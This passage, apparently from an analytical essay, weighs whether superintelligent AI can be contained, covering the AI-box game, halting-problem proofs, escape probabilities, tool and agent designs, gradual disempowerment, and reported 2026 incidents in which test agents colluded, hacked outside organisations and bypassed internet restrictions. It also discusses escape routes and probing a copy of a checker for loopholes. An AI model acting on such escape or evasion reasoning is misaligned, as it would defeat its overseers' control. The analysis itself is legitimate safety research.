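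*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* compares the game with a prison. Guards rarely let prisoners go voluntarily, even prisoners more intelligent than themselves, and the post calls it doubtful that Yudkowsky could talk a guard into releasing him within a few hours. The comparison is fair, although an AI could offer its gatekeeper things a prisoner can't, such as a cure for cancer. It also suggests that no single gatekeeper should be authorized or able to release an AI alone. The rules of the game give the gatekeeper both the right and the sole power to do so, whereas a prison guard has no right to release anyone.

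The number of people involved matters too. Suppose an AI can persuade any given person with probability 0.6, and each person decides independently. If three people must all agree to its release, the chance that it gets out is about 22 per cent. If any one of ten people can release it, the chance is about 99.99 per cent. Yudkowsky suggested trials with committees but left them for others to run. A committee's members might influence each other, so an AI that convinced one might gain an ally in convincing the rest.

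In other ways the game makes escape too hard. The rules don't count it as an escape if the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint with a hidden purpose, or if the AI talks to a janitor who has a phone. A real AI could use either route, and it might be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

### A proof that containment is impossible?

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021) that total containment is impossible because of a limit on what any computer can calculate. They rely on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever on any given input.

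Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can always correctly predict whether a given program will stop or run for ever. Suppose that one could, and call it Halt. Somebody could then write a second program that runs Halt on its own code and does the opposite of what Halt predicts. The second program runs for ever if Halt predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halt predicts that it will run for ever. Halt is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

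Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a checker, which they call Harm(R, D), to decide whether a program R will harm humans when it receives the input D. Their proof runs like this:

1. Suppose that Harm gives the right answer for every program and every input.
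2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program that first runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, does something that harms humans.
3. Running T harms nobody, so the new program harms humans if and only if T stops.
4. Harm's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether T stops.
5. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So Harm doesn't exist.

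They then assume that a superintelligence can run any program, so that checking what it will do is as hard as checking every possible program.

The proof is sound, but it applies only to a control strategy that must allow every harmless action and block every harmful one. Blocking every action would not require telling the two apart. Alfonseca and colleagues recognise this option and illustrate it with a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio waves. They object that complete isolation would forgo the benefits of superintelligence, which repeats Chalmers's point about usefulness. The proof itself depends on isolation, because statement 3 is true only if T can run without affecting the outside world.

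The proof also shows only that no procedure works for every program, so a particular program may still be predictable. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, points out that it is easy to predict the behavior of a program that only prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Similarly, mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement.

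Every checker is wrong about some program, but there is no single program that every checker is wrong about. Any given program with a given input is either harmful or harmless, so either a checker that always answers "harmful" or one that always answers "harmless" must be right about it. Neither checker would help someone who didn't already know the answer. Engineers get that knowledge by writing a program in a way that lets them prove things about it. CSER notes that this approach, called formal verification, has succeeded for software as complex as an operating system.

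In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) develop the same idea for the related problem of ensuring that an AI's outputs are acceptable. An ordinary neural network carries out a fixed number of calculations for each output, so it always stops. If its input is L bits long, one could in principle test all 2ᴸ possible inputs. For an input of 1,000 bits, that is about 10³⁰¹ tests, which is logically possible but far too many to finish. Melo and colleagues suggest an alternative that needs less computation, in which a second program judges each output and replaces any bad one with a harmless one. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining the judge.

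Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the argument that a superintelligence could be confined by restricting the programs it runs. They think that a superintelligence capable of helping with epidemics or poverty would need a full programming language, powerful sensors and information about the state of the world, and that existing methods couldn't verify such a system. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, even one that surpasses humans at every task they routinely face. Both sides have a point, since AI agents now write and run programs in their ordinary work, and removing that ability would make them easier to verify but much less useful.

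Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that an approximate checker could have an arbitrarily small error rate, as long as it isn't zero. They observe that people use smartphones every day without any proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. A tiny error rate is as good as none for most purposes, but it is less reassuring when the program being checked is searching for the errors. If a checker wrongly approved one harmful plan in a million, an AI that could test a billion harmful plans on its own copy of the checker would expect to find about a thousand that pass. The AI's keepers would therefore need to hide the checker or limit the number of attempts.

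Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem. It implies that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, whether a program has a given property, if the property depends only on what the program computes and some programs have it while others don't. Fox disputes this use of the theorem, arguing that containment also depends on *how* a machine computes. Two machines might give identical outputs while only one briefly writes a secret in its memory, where an observer could read it. Rice's theorem doesn't cover such properties, so Fox considers it an open question whether an algorithm could identify every contained machine.

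Fox nevertheless suspects that none could, and cites the AI-box trials in support. This seems to be a mistake. The trials are evidence that a person can be talked into releasing an AI, but they have no bearing on whether an algorithm could sort all possible machines correctly.

### One system or all of them

Suppose that engineers do learn to confine a single superintelligence very reliably. People would still have to keep *every* unfriendly AI+ from power. If a hundred organisations each have one system, and each system independently stays confined with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them do is

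0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An engineer at any one of these organisations could truthfully say that an escape there was very unlikely, yet at least one escape among the hundred would be more likely than not. For a 95 per cent chance that all hundred stay confined, each could have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of escaping. The risk also grows with time. If each has a 0.99 probability of staying confined for one year, the chance that all hundred stay confined for five years is less than 1 per cent.

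The systems are unlikely to be equally secure. If ninety-nine of them each have a 99.9 per cent chance of staying confined and the last has a 50 per cent chance, the chance that all hundred stay confined is about 45 per cent. Making the other ninety-nine perfect would raise it only to 50 per cent, so most of the benefit would come from finding the careless organisation and making it improve or stop.

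Failures may not be independent either. If all hundred organisations used the same confinement software, and the only danger was a flaw in that software, the chance that no AI escaped would be back at 99 per cent. But in the remaining 1 per cent of cases, all hundred AIs might escape together.

This arithmetic makes containment harder to defend when there are many developers. But people can also reduce the number of systems, so it doesn't show that an escape is unavoidable. With five systems instead of a hundred, each with the original reliability of 0.99, the chance that all stay confined is about 95 per cent.

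### Escape and power

An AI that escapes confinement may still be unable to realise its goals. It needs computers to run on, and their owners may notice and disconnect it. People and other AI systems may also try to stop it.

Let q be the probability that an escaped AI gains enough power to realise its goals. In the example with a hundred independent systems, each escapes with probability 0.01, so the chance that at least one escapes and succeeds is

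1 − (1 − 0.01q)¹⁰⁰

This is about 63 per cent if q is 1 and about 10 per cent if q is 0.1. Someone who expects many escapes can therefore still reject the strong inevitability thesis, provided they think q is low and people can keep it low. Bostrom's argument from superpowers is a reason to think q would be high for an AI++ with no comparable rival. For an early AI+ only slightly more capable than a human expert, q could be much lower, although Karnofsky would add that q might rise if the AI could make many copies of itself.

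The word "escape" also covers situations that differ greatly in how much control people keep. An AI might break into an outside computer while still running on its developer's machines, in which case the developer can stop it by switching those machines off. If the AI has copied itself onto computers the developer doesn't control, stopping it could be much harder.

An AI can also have power without escaping. A sealed machine that only answered questions would influence the world a great deal if a government followed all its advice.

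### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for skill in computer attacks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. It described this finding in August in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

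The same month, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR judged that the main motive was to understand how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

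The incident shows that a leading company can believe its agents are isolated when they aren't, and that confinement can fail between agents as well as between agents and the outside world. It doesn't show that a superintelligence could escape any confinement, because the agents were not superintelligent and OpenAI's set-up was clearly faulty. The incident is also relevant to Karnofsky's assumption that large numbers of AI systems would work together. Hundreds of agents cooperated without permission, but for a much smaller purpose than defeating humanity, and about 500 didn't take part in the attack.

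On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests, in incidents going back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that the company had misconfigured the tests, and that harmful software from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. In September, Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reported that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

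A misconfigured test gives weaker evidence about an AI's ability to escape than a well-built one. But people have to configure every real confinement, and they can make the same kind of mistake with a far more capable AI. Two of the most experienced companies in the industry made serious mistakes within a few months of each other, so a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 looks very optimistic for current practice.

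OpenAI's next failure is more troubling because it came after the company had paused some of its training and strengthened its controls. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped the run. But one failed restriction doesn't show that every restriction would fail, and the agent would have faced a different problem on a computer with no physical connection to the internet.

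The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra inside a full simulation, with OpenAI's safeguards against computer attacks switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that in 29.2 per cent of runs the model completed an unasked attack on targets outside its assigned task, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the targets were simulated, these results are evidence about what the model tends to do, not about whether it can escape. The test is also a modest example of what Chalmers recommended, since the institute learned about a dangerous tendency in a virtual world where the attacks could do no damage.

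The agents in the real incidents gained a limited kind of power, access to other people's computers and information, but OpenAI and Anthropic could still investigate and tighten their controls. This counts against the idea that an AI automatically becomes unstoppable once it gets past its restrictions. But it is weak evidence that q would be low for a superintelligence, because these agents were much less capable and at least those at Hugging Face seem to have wanted only to understand a test. OpenAI also discovered only a week after the attack ended that its own agents were probably responsible. Agents that wanted lasting control could have used that week to look for computers that OpenAI couldn't switch off.

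## Would people withhold from an AI the means to act?

An AI doesn't need to escape confinement if people give it access to the outside world. If competition makes giving it access unavoidable, the containment thesis fails, however well engineers can confine an AI. Defenders of the thesis therefore have to show that people can keep refusing an AI the means to act.

### Designs that separate thinking from acting

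Several researchers have proposed kinds of AI that would be useful without doing much in the world. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom discuss oracle AI, which acts only by answering questions. They consider ways to make an oracle safer, such as resetting it after each question so that it can't pursue a plan across several conversations. They conclude that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, since it might have its own goals and choose answers that serve them.

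Karnofsky suggested "tool AI" in the same year, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings. In his scheme, an agent calculates which action would best achieve some aim and then carries it out. A tool does the same calculation but shows the user a summary, including the alternatives and their likely effects. Unlike an oracle with goals, a tool has no reason to trick anyone, because it isn't trying to bring anything about.

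The engineer Eric Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services" in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thinks people could get superintelligent abilities from a large collection of services, each doing a limited task with limited time and resources. One might translate documents, another design circuits, and others would develop new services. AI could then improve rapidly without any single system having broad, long-term goals. Some services would act in the world, for instance by driving cars.

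*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes a "Scientist AI" that would try to explain the world, not to change it or please people. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The paper also suggests using the system as a guardrail for AI agents. The Scientist AI would estimate how likely an agent's next action was to cause harm, and other software would block the action if the probability was too high.

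| Design | What the designers remove | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle AI | Every action except answering | Influence through answers, and possibly goals |
| Tool AI | The step of carrying out a plan | A search for effective plans that people may follow |
| AI services | A single system with broad, lasting goals | Many systems that act within limits |
| Scientist AI | Goals about the world | Predictions that people or agents can act on |

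With each design, somebody else can put back what the designers removed. For example, a user could ask a Scientist AI which action would make an outcome most likely and pass the answer to a program that carries it out. Yudkowsky's paperclip agent works the same way. These designs would therefore help people who wanted to withhold power from an AI, but they wouldn't prevent others from giving it power.

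### When people act on the answers

Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky in *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"* (2012). He pointed out that Google Maps is easy to use safely because its users understand what a route is and what makes one better than another. A superintelligence's plan for curing a disease might have thousands of steps and far more consequences than anyone could read about. The tool would have to choose which consequences to mention, and to choose well it would need a model of what its readers understand and care about. If it chose them by predicting how readers would respond, it would already be selecting its output for its effect on people, much as an agent does.

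This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a tool would automatically be safe, but it is weaker against the view that a tool would be *safer* than an agent. Developers could reward the system for accurate summaries instead of persuasive ones, and a second system could look for omissions. But neither measure would help much if the people in charge couldn't understand the plan well enough to tell whether a summary was accurate.

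People who act on an AI's answers also lend it their own power. An oracle can't change a country's tax rates, but a finance minister who follows its advice can. Suppose the minister follows the oracle's recommendation in 98 per cent of decisions, and would have chosen the same option anyway in 90 per cent. The oracle then changes what the minister does in at least 8 per cent of decisions, even though it has access only to a screen.

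AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, an essay by forecasters who expect AI to advance very quickly, gives a possible example. In 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs on many countries using calculations that made little economic sense. Four of the most popular AI models had recommended the same calculations when people asked them how to set tariffs. The government denied using AI but did not explain who had done the calculations. If officials did copy a chatbot's answer, a system that could not act on its own changed the terms of world trade.

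Borrowed power is limited, however, because the adviser's recommendations have to seem reasonable to the person who carries them out, and that person can stop following them. People would probably stop listening to an oracle that openly recommended giving it control of a nuclear arsenal. But a long series of small recommendations, each sensible by itself, would be much harder to recognise as a bid for power.

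### Why tools tend to become agents

Chalmers also considers AI systems that answer questions or carry out particular tasks but have no goals of their own. He accepts that they might pose fewer risks in responsible hands. But he doubts that this approach would be stable in the long run, because somebody will probably build an AI with the full range of human mental capacities eventually, if only by copying a human brain in software. Limited AI might therefore protect people for decades without making the containment thesis true, because that thesis has no time limit.

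Gwern gives a more detailed reason to expect instability in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents are better than tools at getting things done, because they don't have to wait for a person to approve and carry out each action.
2. Agents are also better at *thinking*, because they can choose what data to study, when to use other software and how long to work on a problem.
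3. So people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools, and investment will go to agents.

A simple calculation supports the first premise. If a task takes 200 actions of three seconds each, an agent can finish it in ten minutes. If a person spends two minutes checking each action, the task takes nearly seven hours. Checking only every twentieth action reduces this to half an hour but leaves 190 actions unchecked. As AI gets faster, human checking takes up a larger share of the total time, and people are more tempted to do less of it.

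The second premise matters more for containment. If tools were as intelligent as agents but slower, a cautious government could accept the delay and still get the best available answers. If Gwern is right, withholding access makes the answers worse. AI development since 2016 mostly supports him, because developers now train leading models partly by trial and error and let them search the web and run programs while they work on a question. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is otherwise sceptical of claims about superintelligence, says in Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* that he expects AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations. He regards this as a limit on the speed of progress, but it also gives developers a reason to want their systems inside those organisations.

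Gwern's argument shows that people will give AI *some* access, but not that they will give it enough to achieve goals that humans oppose. An agent that can edit a company's code might have no authority to spend its money. An agent that runs programs inside a sealed computer gets many of the advantages in the second premise without affecting anyone outside. Drexler's proposal gives AI services this kind of partial access, letting them act only within limits on their tasks and resources. The proposal to use Scientist AI as a guardrail also assumes that other people will build agents. It is harder to tell whether competition would steadily loosen these limits, but employers have a reason for restraint that Gwern's comparison between tools and agents leaves out. A company gains nothing from giving an agent access that it doesn't need for its work, and may lose a great deal if the agent misuses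 that access.

### Does capability have to become power?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, give the most developed case that institutions can prevent capable AI from becoming powerful. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Their argument about power can be put in four steps:

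1. The effects of AI depend on power, which is the ability to modify one's environment, and not on intelligence as such.
2. Humans are powerful mainly because of their tools and knowledge, not because of their biology, and AI adds to those tools.
3. An AI system gets power only when people build it into products, adopt those products and give them permission to act.
4. So people and institutions can intervene between the development of a capability and the exercise of power.

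dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on a debate between Kapoor and one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, locates the heart of the disagreement in the last step. People who fear superintelligence tend to treat a more capable AI as a more powerful one, and therefore concentrate on the risk of losing control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't take the move from capability to power for granted. They concentrate on who uses AI and under what rules.

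Narayanan and Kapoor recommend methods that engineers already apply to other dangerous systems. Auditors can test an AI before and during use, monitoring can catch unusual behaviour, and fail-safes can shut a system down when something goes wrong. The principle of least privilege, which comes from computer security, is to give each program only the access its job requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's work. They also think that a system would have to prove reliable in less important settings before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

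The last point is true of ordinary technology but is much less reassuring about an unfriendly AI+. If a system completes 10,000 tasks without a serious failure, its failure rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure 95 per cent of the time. But this inference holds only if future tasks are like past ones. A machine clever enough to know that people were testing it might behave well until they gave it the access it needed because of its good record. Least privilege doesn't have this weakness, since it limits what a system can do whether or not people trust it.

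The essay by the AI Futures Project disputes both the definition and the forecast, and treats the switch from intelligence to power as an evasion. Comparisons of intelligence may be unclear in close cases, but nobody doubts that Mozart was more intelligent than a tree shrew, and the essay expects the difference between AI and humans to become about as obvious. This is a fair answer to the claim that superintelligence is incoherent, but it doesn't address step 3, because a being can be far more intelligent than its keepers and still have no permission to do anything.

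The forecasters' reply about adoption is stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that hospitals and courts have been slow to use AI for important decisions. The AI Futures Project answers that the pace depends on the most aggressive users, not the most careful ones. In its scenario, the most important users are AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own systems and can start using a new model immediately. If rapid self-improvement happens inside a company, slow adoption elsewhere won't delay it. The forecasters add that AI companies could then use a superintelligence to overcome other obstacles, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. This further claim needs its own defence, because it assumes that the superintelligence would already have enough influence over institutions to remove the limits they place on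 it.

Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their position in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They say many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems", so an AI couldn't remove them just by improving its own design. They think people can control AI even without giving it the right goals, and that doing so doesn't seem particularly hard. They describe their view as as much a prescription as a prediction, and acknowledge that the whole thesis might be wrong, particularly if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

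A limit that people "should" maintain lasts only while they do maintain it. But the containment thesis is also about what people *can* do, so Narayanan and Kapoor's framework supports the thesis better than reading the framework purely as a forecast might suggest. If institutions really have many opportunities to intervene, an AI's gaining power is avoidable even if they use none of them.

In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan clarify that they never used slow adoption to argue that misuse would be rare. Their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They are writing about human attackers, but an unfriendly AI with an internet connection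 would be in much the same position. It could break into a company's computers without waiting for the company to adopt it. Slow adoption therefore limits the power people give an AI much more than the power an AI takes.

In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that attempts to keep capable AI out of the wrong hands will work, since rivals can match the leading systems within months. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and recover from them, for example by helping hospitals and power grids find and repair flaws in their software. Resilience would also back up containment by reducing the chance that an AI with some access could gain more. But letting capabilities spread while strengthening defences leaves more people able to connect an unfriendly AI to whatever they like.

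Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, an AI would find it hard to persuade people to grant it access that they had good reason to refuse. The 2026 finding that AI raised far more money for charity than professional canvassers is some evidence against this prediction but doesn't refute it, because a donor may be happy to give.

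### How much access do people give AI now?

Surveys of AI use can easily overstate how much power people have handed over. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making. The guide to AI as Normal Technology responds to this kind of statistic with an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12 per cent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent in 2023. The two surveys evidently counted different things. A doctor who asks for a second opinion still makes the decision, so even the higher figure mostly measures the use of AI as an oracle.

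The AI Futures Project reports a survey in which 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and notes that the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in 2025. These figures show that governments are adopting AI, but not what the AI systems have authority to do.

Software development gives better evidence about autonomy, because AI systems there carry out actions as well as suggest them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) examined how people used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20 per cent of sessions, while very experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users. As people gain trust,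 they seem to stop approving actions in advance and instead supervise the agent while it works. Supervision is enough if mistakes are slow or reversible, as most programming mistakes are, but it would be a poor safeguard against an action that takes a second and can't be undone.

Agents can also work for longer without help. Writing with three colleagues in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan criticised Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for about $900. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google didn't publish the code or clearly define what counted as human intervention. The five still accepted that the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work almost autonomously for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks. According to a participant in *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, an online discussion of the original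 essay, Narayanan said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Long programming projects are a step towards that, though they don't meet his test.

A dispute in early 2026 shows that a government may punish an AI supplier for limiting how its model is used, and that rival suppliers stand to gain from accepting the government's terms. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's leading model for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic wanted to keep its ban on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The government then designated the company a supply chain risk, which the essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute lists as a worrying example of official control over AI companies. Only the ban on autonomous weapons concerned what an AI may do by itself, and the Pentagon's demand doesn't prove that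 it planned to build such weapons.

This evidence shows people giving AI more access where it is useful and mistakes do little harm. It is weaker evidence about settings where mistakes could do serious harm. OpenAI's pauses after the alarming incidents of 2026 also show that a company can withdraw access, at least from systems it runs itself.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humans could lose control through a long series of small decisions, each of which looks sensible, without any AI breaking out, seizing power or even planning to. Most other arguments about giving power to AI are about somebody making one very bad decision.

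Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human beings. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need the cooperation of taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do all this work more cheaply, these institutions will need people less and have less reason to respond to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which don't depend much on taxing their citizens and are often less responsive to what they want.

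The changes would also reinforce each other. Companies that made large profits from AI could spend the money lobbying for weaker rules, which would let them replace more people with AI. AI systems that produced most of the news and entertainment could shape what voters thought about the rules and about replacing people. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the result could be irreversible and amount to an existential catastrophe.

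Nobody might stop this process even if everybody could see it. Suppose that each of 1,000 companies can replace its human managers with AI. Doing so earns the company 1 unit, but it weakens human control in a way that costs 2 units, spread evenly over all 1,000 companies. The company bears only 0.002 units of that cost, so it gains 0.998 units overall. If all 1,000 companies do the same, each gains 1 unit and loses 2. They would all be better off with a rule against it, although none would benefit from refusing alone. A government could impose such a rule, but governments also compete with each other.

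People might appear to be in control throughout. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, thezvi says of "meaningful" human control that people who have control in name but can't exercise it have already lost it. A company's board of directors might keep the legal right to dismiss its AI managers long after its staff had forgotten how to run the company without them.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) classifies losses of control by severity, meaning how many people they affect and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Gradual disempowerment would start with low persistence. A company that gave its scheduling to an AI last month can take it back next week, but if the last people who knew how to do the job retired ten years ago, taking it back would be a major project. People would therefore have the best chance of reversing the process early,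 when they had the least evidence that they needed to.

One objection is that people would still own the AI systems and could tax the wealth they produced, much as retired people can live comfortably on investments without working. But investors depend on courts and police to enforce their property rights, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that the state would have fewer reasons to protect people who contributed nothing. Retired people today live in countries that still depend on human workers and soldiers.

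Another objection is that AI systems with the right goals would help people notice the danger and act together against it. A voter could ask an honest AI adviser which policies would weaken human control, and thousands of advisers could help negotiate an agreement. This is probably the best reason for optimism. However, an AI that faithfully serves a company serves that company's interests, not everyone's. Honest lawyers on each side of a dispute can do exactly what their clients ask and still produce a lawsuit that ruins both clients. Good advisers make agreement easier, but people would still have to want an agreement more than an advantage over their rivals.

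It is also unclear who would end up with the power. If a few owners direct the AI systems that run everything, most people have lost control but AI hasn't gained it. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, notes that not every loss of human power is equally bad, since a cruel dictator losing control of society is different from a democracy losing it. He also argues that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this remains speculative. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would lose their bargaining power, but this is open to the same doubt because it depends on AI replacing people almost everywhere. If humans remained essential in even a few important roles, such as the police or the courts, they would keep some of that power.

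### Power by gift and the two theses

When people supply the power, the dispute between strong inevitability and containment depends on whether people can coordinate, rather than on how much intelligence can achieve by itself. Whether people can coordinate is also the main question about the premise the two theses share, that nobody can avoid creating an unfriendly AI+, which creates a difficulty for defenders of containment.

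Many people accept the shared premise because they expect competition between companies and states to defeat every attempt at restraint. But if rivals can't stop each other from building AI+, it seems odd to be confident that they can stop each other from using it. A military that races to build AI+ before its enemy does presumably intends to use it. A defender of containment therefore needs a reason to think that withholding power from AI+ is easier than preventing it from being built.

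There are some reasons to think people would withhold the means to act from an AI+. An owner who keeps one confined still gets its answers, and so gives up less than someone who builds nothing. People can also restrict access by degrees, for example by allowing an AI to write software but not to control weapons. And owners have a selfish motive to restrict a machine that might turn on them, whereas a state that refuses to build AI+ mainly protects others if its rivals build one anyway. But that motive depends on recognising the danger, and an owner who believes that an unfriendly AI+ is friendly has no reason beyond general caution to withhold anything.

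Gradual disempowerment complicates the contrast further. The strong inevitability thesis requires an unfriendly AI+ that can realise its goals, but there might be no such machine in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario. Thousands of AI systems could each do a limited job for a particular employer, with none able to realise its goals against the others, while the system as a whole stopped serving people. The containment thesis could then be true, because people had avoided creating any single AI that could realise unfriendly goals, and humanity could still lose control.
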